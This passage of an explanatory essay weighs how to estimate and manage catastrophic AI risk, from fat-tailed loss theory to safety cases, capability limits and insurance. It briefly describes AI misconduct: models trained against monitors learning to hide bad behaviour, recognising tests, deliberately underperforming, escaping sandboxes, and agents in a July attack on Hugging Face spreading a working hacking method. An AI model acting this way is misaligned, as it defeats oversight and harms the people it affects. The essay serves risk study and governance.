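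He made the total finite by assuming a floor below which consumption can't fall, and he didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. He tied the floor to the value people place on the survival of civilisation. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and with risk aversion of 2, an extra unit of consumption could be worth at most 10,000 times as much as it is today. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1% and the maximum rises to a million times as much. The total therefore depends heavily on the value people place on civilisation's survival, which nobody knows even roughly.

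Weitzman allowed an exception for cases where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. A fault that can only erase one company's files is such a case, even if its distribution of losses appears to have a fat tail. If the theorem applies at all, it applies to harms that could spread through the whole economy. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

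### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, answered in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He developed this argument in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One of these conditions is that people regard the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagines a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original formula, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

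Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If the worst asteroids would cause an unlimited expected loss but nobody could stop them, that loss would be irrelevant to what anyone should do. Likewise, the expected loss from an AI disaster is irrelevant to whether to adopt a safeguard that couldn't prevent it.

His third argument uses economic data he collected for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He looked for large falls in output per person over ten years. Falls of at least 15% made up 11% of his observations, and falls of more than 50% made up 1.1%. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst. The tail index was about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply, because with an index of 3 the theorem would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher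 than economists normally observe.

That threshold seems to be too high by one. If the index and risk aversion are both 3, each further tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times as rare but makes an extra unit 1,000 times as valuable, so each adds the same amount and the total is infinite. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent for the probability of each exact level of consumption, while his data give the exponent for falling below a level, which is larger by one. For the largest disasters, the corrected threshold is about 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, compared with Weitzman's value of 2 for risk aversion. The historical record is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus thought, although it doesn't show that the theorem's conditions hold.

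The record is even weaker evidence about AI, because the countries in the data could trade with and receive aid from other countries, and no AI system caused any of the falls. Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement", along with asteroids and financial meltdowns, as a possible tail event that deserves attention even if climate change doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

The most useful part of his reply is a test for whether the tail matters. City planners might consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century and calculate that buildings should be at least 100 metres from a fault line. They then repeat the calculation with rarer earthquakes included. If the distance stops changing much, they can safely ignore the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance. A developer deciding how much monitoring to pay for could run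 the same test by setting the worst possible loss at $1 billion, then $100 billion, then $10 trillion. If the right amount of monitoring barely changes, the expected loss is a usable guide even though nobody knows how large the loss could be.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but its authors can make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To estimate the overall chance, a reader also has to consider how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is unsound.

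Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is flawed. Since the argument must be one or the other, the total probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where P(X | A) is the chance of the catastrophe given a sound argument. Suppose the report's figure is one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then

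P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the chance of a flaw. If the authors refined their work and brought their own figure down to one in a billion, the total would only fall to about ten in a million. They would do better to have someone check the argument.

The adjustment is large only when the original estimate is very small. A 1% chance of a flaw barely changes an estimate of 10%. The chance of a flaw is much higher for the June preprint's estimate of a 12.8% chance of losing control of AI, but correcting the flaw could move that figure in either direction. When a report gives a risk of one in a million, almost any other answer is higher. Ord and colleagues also use this point to answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk.

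Herzog's lower estimate, 0.002% over a century, is small enough for the adjustment to matter. If there is a 5% chance that his model is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is about 0.052%, or 26 times his estimate. Both inputs are invented, but it would be hard to defend values low enough to make the adjustment negligible.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which found that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. That range understates how many papers are flawed, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained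 errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. A model can also leave out something important even when the theory behind it is sound. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of four to eight megatons of TNT. It released 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists had left reactions involving one form of lithium out of their model, and those reactions supplied most of the energy.

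A risk analyst would have made the same kind of mistake by correctly measuring every firewall around OpenAI's test sandboxes but leaving out the package service the sandboxes shared.

Theory errors are harder to anticipate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its temperature and got 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. Researchers who estimate the risk from advanced AI have no theory as well tested as Kelvin's was, so they should probably allow for a larger chance that their theory is wrong than physicists do.

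### The case of the particle colliders

Physicists faced these problems when critics worried that a particle collider might create a form of matter that would consume the planet. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion for each year that one American collider operated. Ord and colleagues point out that if each of the roughly 30 steps in the analysis had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in it would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

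The argument did have a flaw, because the physicists had relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth. Even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone able to observe this would be living on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake. Their revised estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The case supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss serious flaws, but it also shows that a flawed safety argument can have a correct conclusion.

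A later analysis, for the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, used several arguments against the fear of black holes, each covering the case in which the one before it fails. The first was that any black holes would vanish almost at once. If they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would already have done visible damage. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

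Adding an independent argument sharply reduces the chance of model error. If two such arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are, and the total in the earlier example drops from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. But arguments can share a cause of failure. If a developer bases one argument on safety tests and another on monitoring, but the same AI model judges the results of both, the two arguments aren't independent.

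Some of the probabilities that experts have quoted are too small for even several good arguments to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the black hole analysis, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance of an undetected mistake in any human argument is vastly larger than that.

### Does the correction prove too much?

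The formula doesn't forbid every action just because no argument is perfect. Nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The risks don't cancel for agents that can hack, because people can describe how such an agent might do great damage but have no comparable account of how leaving it switched off would. A developer could argue that delaying AI also causes deaths, for example by delaying new medicines, but it would then have to estimate those deaths instead of assuming that the two sides balance.

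The formula's greater weakness is that almost nobody knows how to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example, that risk was one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the total would be one in a million and the flaw wouldn't matter. If it were one in ten, the total would be about one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to evaluate. Their formula is therefore useful for showing that a tiny published figure can't be trusted, but it is poor at supplying a replacement.

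The paper also applies its argument to itself. In its main example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and the paper raises that to one in a million. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that published risks should be accepted as they stand. That reader should still use about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### When there is no single accident

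A list of separate events is a poor starting point for assessing the gradual, accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes. In Kasirzadeh's illustrative story, set in 2040, AI systems have flooded public debate with false material, criminals can launch attacks from networks of insecure household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

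A list of separate risks can miss the damage they would do in combination. Suppose three disruptions each have a 10% chance of happening in a year and would each cost $1 billion. Adding them up gives an expected loss of $0.3 billion. But suppose all three together would cause a collapse costing $1 trillion. If they are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, which adds $1 billion to the expected loss. If the first disruption raises the chance of each of the others to 50%, the chance of all three is 2.5%, which adds $25 billion. The combination, which the list omits, then accounts for more than 98% of the expected loss.

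An analyst can account for three disruptions happening at once by listing the combination with its own probability and damage. This works for three disruptions, but 50 have more than a quadrillion possible combinations, so the analyst would need some idea of which ones matter. Kasirzadeh proposes simulating how economic, political and military systems affect one another, and monitoring them to detect when they are close to a breaking point.

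The hypothesis assumes that different AI systems cause harm in many places at once, that the harm spreads between connected institutions, that the effects strengthen one another, and that society gradually loses its ability to recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But connections can also help societies respond: during the pandemic, researchers shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks of the first reports, and companies shipped vaccines across the world within about a year. Determining whether connections make a collapse more likely overall requires data, and Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment and leaves the measurements to later work.

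### Harm that begins at a threshold

Some systems show no damage until they pass a threshold. Suppose a power grid copes with any load up to 100 units and collapses above that. If the yearly peak averages 90 with a standard deviation of 5, and follows a bell curve, the chance of a collapse is 2.3% a year. If the average rises to 95, the chance is 16%. A 6% increase in load has made a collapse seven times as likely, but most years still pass without damage, so someone who estimates the risk from past damage would probably miss the change.

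*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Its model has a control parameter, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on a system. The system stays in a safe state, with zero loss, until the parameter crosses a critical threshold, and then it jumps to a harmful state. Perrier claims that in this model the chance of a very large loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, so a developer could limit the chance of such a loss by limiting the chance of a crossing.

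His main worked example doesn't support the claim, because the harm in it grows with the distance past the threshold, so a very large loss requires going far beyond it. In the power grid, when the peak averages 90, it has a 2.3% chance of passing 100 but only about a 1 in 32,000 chance of passing 110. If the worst losses begin at 110, they are about 700 times as rare as passing 100.

The power grid's losses also needn't have a heavy tail. The load follows a bell curve, so if the damage rises in proportion to the excess load, the probability of a loss falls very quickly as its size increases. Perrier's example has a heavy tail because he assumes that the control parameter can take extreme values fairly often. That assumption may be reasonable for computing power, which has grown enormously, but it doesn't follow from having a threshold.

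The paper contains no data, and nobody has identified a parameter that behaves this way in a working AI system. The July attack on Hugging Face partly fit this pattern, since hundreds of agents quickly joined after a few had shared a method that worked. But we can't tell from one episode where a threshold lies, or whether half as many agents would have behaved the same way.

The threshold idea is still a useful warning about incident records, because many years without harm are weak evidence about what will happen when developers run ten times as many agents.

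### When the probability changes

A probability in a risk assessment describes AI systems at a particular date. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how fast such figures go out of date by recording how far each model gets, without human help, through the many steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. During 2026, newer models got further than older ones, and for the first time a model completed the whole attack in some of its attempts.

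Small improvements at each step can cause this kind of change. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time. It completes the attack in about 1.2% of its attempts (0.8²⁰). At 90% per step, the figure is 12%, and at 95% it is 36%. An analyst who tested the first model and saw no complete attacks in 30 attempts could easily have called the event very unlikely and been badly wrong about the next model.

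The changes also matter within a single year. In an invented example, the chance of a serious break-in is 1 in 10,000 in January and doubles every four months. An analyst who multiplies January's figure by 12 gets 0.12% for the year. Adding up the rising monthly figures gives 0.37%, about three times as much. The following year's risk would be eight times as high.

Analysts can respond by testing every new model and using a trend instead of a fixed number. This is an improvement, but damage may not follow the same trend as test results. Nobody was defending the institute's simulated network, whereas many companies have staff and software looking for intruders. Defenders can also use the new models to find and repair their own weaknesses. The chance that an attack succeeds against a well-run bank might therefore fall even as the models' test results rise, while the chance for a small hospital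 with old software might rise faster than analysts would expect from those results.

### When people and models react

Attackers, unlike storms, change their plans when defences change. Suppose hackers use a route into a company that works 30% of the time. The company repairs it so that it works only 1% of the time, and its risk model predicts a 30-fold drop in the chance that an attempt succeeds. But the hackers switch to a second route that works 10% of the time, so the chance falls only threefold.

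A model in training can react in a similar way, even without intent. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off a monitor, the training rewards well-hidden bad behaviour as much as good behaviour, because both reduce the number of alarms. Alarms that were a fair measure of misbehaviour before the training may therefore be a poor one afterwards. Measured rates also become unreliable when models recognise tests.

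Forecasts can also change what they predict. A company that hears it has a 10% chance of a major breach may fix the weakness, and when no breach follows, critics may call the forecast a false alarm. It is more dangerous when a low forecast leads a company to drop the precautions that kept the risk low. For example, a company that pays for constant monitoring might calculate that its chance of a serious escape is 1 in 10,000 and decide that such a small risk doesn't justify the cost, even though the risk is that small because of the monitoring.

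Forecasters can avoid that last mistake by giving two probabilities, one with the safeguard and one without. They can also model hackers' choice of route by assuming they take the best one available. Both methods work as long as forecasters can list the possible reactions, but a hacker or an AI model may find a route that isn't on the list, as the agents in July did.

### What a fuller model can repair

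Better models can fix many of these errors. Analysts can include the chance that their argument is flawed, link disruptions that make one another worse, and let probabilities rise over time. They can also admit that they don't know the tail index. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the index for AI accidents is 2, a 9% chance that it is 1.1, and a 1% chance that it is 0.5 with a limit of $100 trillion. The average losses in the three cases are $2 million, $11 million and $10 billion, so the overall average is

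0.9 × $2 million + 0.09 × $11 million + 0.01 × $10,000 million ≈ $103 million

An analyst who had ignored the last possibility would have got about $3 million. The 1% doubt accounts for about 97% of the answer.

At this stage the figure is mostly a guess, but data can improve it. Suppose the analyst obtains complete records of 100 accidents, and none of them cost more than $1 billion. If the index were 0.5, one accident in 32 would exceed that amount, so the chance of seeing none in 100 would be only about 4%. The records therefore make the heaviest tail much less plausible, and the average falls from $103 million to about $7 million. This is a strong argument for keeping good incident records, including the size of each loss, and it shows that probability is useful in this field.

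The calculation assumes that large accidents come from the same distribution as small ones. If the worst disasters have separate causes, like the ruinous fires in Wentworth's insurance story, even 10,000 records of smaller accidents would contain no information about them. An analyst can still include such a disaster in the calculation, but has to estimate its probability from an argument about how it would happen, and that argument may be flawed.

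## How can decisions be made without a reliable probability?

Without a reliable probability, decision-makers can set a risk limit with a margin for error, tie safeguards to what a model can do, require a written argument that the system is safe, or give extra weight to the worst plausible outcome. These approaches need different evidence and can lead to different decisions in the same case.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give its customers' new agent internet access. Its analysts put the chance that the connected agent causes a catastrophe between one in a million and one in a thousand a year. A catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and access would bring benefits worth $3 million a year. The expected loss is therefore between $10,000 and $10 million a year, so access looks well worth granting if the lowest estimate is right but a bad mistake if the highest is.

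### Numerical limits

A numerical limit is the highest probability of a given harm that a developer or government will accept. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants was much stricter. It set the yearly limit for an accident with N or more deaths at

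0.001 / N²

For 50 deaths, that is 1 in 2.5 million, or 500 times lower than the British figure.

If the agent's catastrophe would kill 50 people, the top of its range is five times the British limit and the bottom is far below it. Under the Dutch guideline, even the bottom of the range is too high. How much risk to accept is a political choice, so no calculation can settle which country was right.

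The developer also has to choose a figure from its range. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which fails the British limit of 1 in 5,000. If each tenfold step is equally likely to contain the true value, the average is about 1 in 6,900, which passes. The analysts have no evidence for either assumption, so a test against the limit is no more reliable than the estimate. A cautious regulator could require the developer to use the top of the range unless it finds evidence for a lower figure. By the rule of three, it would take about 15,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the figure is below 1 in 5,000, so the evidence would have to come from measuring how often the safeguards fail.

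A risk limit for each company can still allow a high total risk. If ten developers each run a 1 in 5,000 risk of causing a catastrophe per year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 500 per year.

AI developers have mostly avoided putting a number on the risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 developers' safety policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may be more careful than its policy suggests. But a developer that states no limit still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it pays for, and outsiders can't see when that limit changes.

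### Limits triggered by what a model can do

Developers can avoid estimating the chance of a catastrophe by setting a capability limit, a level of ability at which they commit to having certain safeguards in place. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies now have such policies. Stelling and colleagues want each limit to pair a measure of danger with a measure of control, backed by a risk model that explains why the pair keeps the remaining risk acceptable. If the developer can't meet the control measure, it should pause.

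The policy for the hypothetical agent might use a test in which the agent attacks a simulated company network. If the agent completes the attack in more than 10% of its attempts, it gets internet access only once a monitor catches at least 99% of the forbidden actions that testers plant. Suppose the agent succeeds in 15% of its attempts and the monitor catches 96% of the planted actions. The developer must then refuse access until the monitor reaches 99%, wherever the true risk lies in the range.

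These measurements can also mislead. In a test of 30 attempts, an agent with a true success rate of 15% has about a one in three chance of scoring 10% or less, so the developer should set the limit well below the level it considers dangerous. A larger test would reduce that error, but it wouldn't help if the agent deliberately did badly.

Capability limits can slow AI development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy, and it applied its strictest controls before it was sure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many of Astra's training and testing jobs had to wait for secure environments, and that the company said the higher standards had caused significant costs and delays.

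The main objection is that companies may set the limits to suit themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation and that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company uses the others as its baseline, standards can fall across the industry without any company looking careless.

A proposal from OpenAI, reported on December 1, 2026, depends heavily on the choice of measure. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit. They would base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

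OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. In a September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI had already called for compulsory national rules based on capability. If a regulator ran its own tests, companies would have less room to do what is convenient for them.

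### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and suggest that AI companies and governments could too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context, so a case for an agent that works offline does not cover the same agent with internet access.

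A developer can argue that its model isn't able to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that tests of ability were enough to rule out irreversible loss of control by the models it had seen by then, but that ruling it out for much more capable models might require other evidence. Since the break-ins of 2026, developers of the leading models can hardly argue that their agents are unable to hack.

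For the hypothetical agent, the developer would have to base its safety argument mainly on the agent's safeguards. It might show that the agent can reach only an approved list of sites, that a separate system reviews every action, and that the developer's best hacking models failed to escape the same restrictions. Reviewers could accept that argument for the approved sites and reject it for the open internet. This is an advantage over a numerical limit, which the agent can only pass or fail.

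In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors, because new and complicated behaviour can appear at each level of capability.

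Under the proposal, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would check training tasks for rewards that encourage cheating, and would track whether models recognise tests, with set levels that block further progress. They would also use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. Several of these measures address faults that contributed to the July attack.

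IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under rules OpenAI has proposed, several senior managers could each veto a training run, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alarm in time, training would stop automatically. These rules are useful against haste, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to continue.

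The September guidelines don't cover how staff or customers use a finished model, so they wouldn't settle the question about the invented agent. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers them far better than current practice but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that they rely on listing risks one by one. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would give developers more warnings to learn from.

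A safety case can also persuade people without being sound. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. A review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". An AI developer that wants to release a model is under similar pressure to decide that the model is safe and then write an argument to support that conclusion. The best protection would be reviewers who are paid to find flaws and lose nothing if the release is late.

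### Precautionary rules

Precautionary rules range in strength from allowing people to act against a serious danger before they have proof of it to forbidding an activity until someone shows that it is safe. OpenAI has taken a strong position on fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human direction. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company thinks nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely". Someone would have to define "safely" before this rule could have much effect.

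The strictest rule for choosing between options looks only at the worst outcome of each. For the invented agent, that means refusing access even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a trillion. A milder rule puts a weight w on the top of the range and the rest on the bottom:

expected loss = w × $10 million + (1 − w) × $10,000

With a weight of 30%, the result is just over $3 million, about the same as the benefit of access. A developer that gives the worst estimate more than 30% weight should refuse. The weight expresses how cautious the developer wants to be, and no test can measure it.

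Precaution can also forbid both action and inaction, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued. Suppose the connected agent would find flaws in hospital software before criminals did. Refusing it access could then also lead to a catastrophe, so a rule against anything that might cause one would forbid every option. The developer can make the rule usable by comparing the worst plausible result of each option, including doing nothing, by the same standard of evidence.

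Testing first may be better than either granting or refusing access now. Suppose the developer thinks the two ends of the range are equally likely, and that three months of tests would reveal which is right. On average, immediate access would lose about $2 million over the year, and refusing would gain nothing. Testing first has a 50% chance of leading to nine months of safe-looking access, worth about $2.2 million, so its average value is about $1.1 million minus the cost of the tests.

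The drawbacks of caution also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. If customers move to a less careful company, a precaution can cost its developer money without making anyone safer. Thezvi reasonably suggests that some risk of damage is acceptable if the developer could easily pay for the damage and does pay. He thinks the case is very different if the damage might not be limited to what the developer could easily pay for.

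### What would change the answer

| Approach | Answer for the invented agent | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit of 1 in 5,000, applied to the top of the range | No access | Evidence that brings the top of the range below 1 in 5,000 |
| Capability limit | No access yet | A monitor that catches 99% of planted actions |
| Safety case | Approved sites only | An unmonitored route to other sites would mean no access; proof that the safeguards work on the open internet would mean full access |
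| Precautionary rule with a 50% weight on the worst estimate | No access | Benefits above about $5 million a year, or a worst estimate below about 1 in 1,700 |

Of these rules, only the precautionary one takes the benefit into account. The numerical limit would forbid access at a probability of 1 in 1,000 even if the agent were likely to save thousands of lives. But a developer can't get around the numerical limit with an optimistic sales forecast.

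OpenAI has faced this decision in practice and has answered it differently for different stages of a model's development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Models get broader access once they are in use, when the company has more evidence about their behaviour. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This approach combines a precautionary rule for the least understood stage with something like a safety case for the later ones, and neither requires knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

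### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

All of these approaches can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. Harvard's Belfer Center published one in October 2026 on a major AI-assisted terrorist attack. It covers misuse by people, although the Harvard Gazette article opens with a question about AI "running amok".

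Casper, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, expects such an attack to involve either a poorly protected closed model, which people can use only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Developers of closed models can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and block suspicious users. Casper thinks these measures are strong when a company uses all of them well.

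Most safeguards don't work once people have their own copy of the model. Casper says that removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models altered this way. He estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, and expected one to match the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

The pre-mortem shows that releasing an open model deserves extra caution, even without a probability. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after a near miss but can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. The case for urgency is less certain, because there is still little public evidence that AI has made terrorists much more capable, and they have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones.

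### Pricing imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such scenarios with numbers, following the example of an exercise that the US Treasury runs with insurers. In 2024 the Treasury described a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the time of day and the wind direction, and asked each insurer how much it would lose.

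Under the proposal, an agency would write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer will cover and at what price, would estimate the catastrophe's yearly probability and cost. They would also keep updating their estimates for disasters that have happened. The agency would combine the results, publish them with the story, and repeat the process with a new story.

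The gain is that analysts would stop ignoring disasters merely because they haven't happened yet. If λ is a scenario's yearly frequency, ξ is its average cost and π is the chance that an analyst would have allowed for it anyway, an analyst who relies on past events underestimates the yearly loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A $5 billion disaster that happens once in 1,000 years on average has an expected cost of $5 million a year. If there is a 20% chance that the analyst allowed for it, the analyst's estimate is too low by an average of $4 million a year.

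This assumes that the underwriters' errors average out, but there is no real event to check their estimates against. Suppose they consider 1,000 scenarios and give each a chance of one in a million, the smallest number they feel comfortable with. If the true chance of each is one in a billion, they will report a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 when the real figure is one in a million, and those two figures are the ends of the invented agent's range.

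Vivid stories make people more likely to misjudge probabilities. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, even though adding a condition cannot make an event more likely.

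Carpenter and colleagues recognise that inflated estimates could make a regulator ban or delay something harmless. They want to keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. This separation is sensible, but their mathematical case for it assumes that underwriters correct their estimates more strongly as the imagined disaster grows, and nobody has tested this with AI scenarios. They acknowledge that analysts who do the exercise may become overconfident about the disasters still missing from their list. The method excludes slow, cumulative harm by design.

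The stories may be more useful than the prices. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a moment when someone could have prevented the disaster, so that a government can prepare to act at that point. A scenario can reveal a missing safeguard even if its estimated probability is badly wrong. But publishing every detail could help an attacker, so an agency would probably have to keep some stories secret.

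### What a refusal to insure shows

Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Other insurers were selling cover. In 2025, some at Lloyd's of London began offering policies, developed by the start-up Armilla, for legal claims over AI tools that perform badly. All of this predates the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed what insurers will offer.

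A refusal to insure doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. American home insurance has excluded nuclear accidents for decades, although they are extremely rare. After the September 11 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism because they couldn't estimate the risk and feared enormous claims. Congress agreed to share the largest losses so that insurers would offer cover again. Insurers do best with many small, unrelated losses. A fault in one widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once, which is a good reason to refuse cover even if the fault is unlikely.

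An insurer's refusal to cover a risk shows that a company whose business is pricing risk doesn't think it can price this one profitably. That should count against a developer's claim to know that the risk is tiny, though the insurer may lack the developer's private data.

An insurer's willingness to sell cover is equally weak evidence of safety, because policies cap the payout. Suppose an insurer covers the invented agent for up to $25 million. Its expected payout for catastrophes is $25 a year if the annual chance of one is one in a million, and $25,000 a year if the chance is one in a thousand. The insurer could charge $50,000 a year and expect a profit from this part of the cover without deciding which estimate is right. The developer would be left with the other $9.975 billion of damage from a catastrophe, and the victims and the public would bear whatever it couldn't pay.
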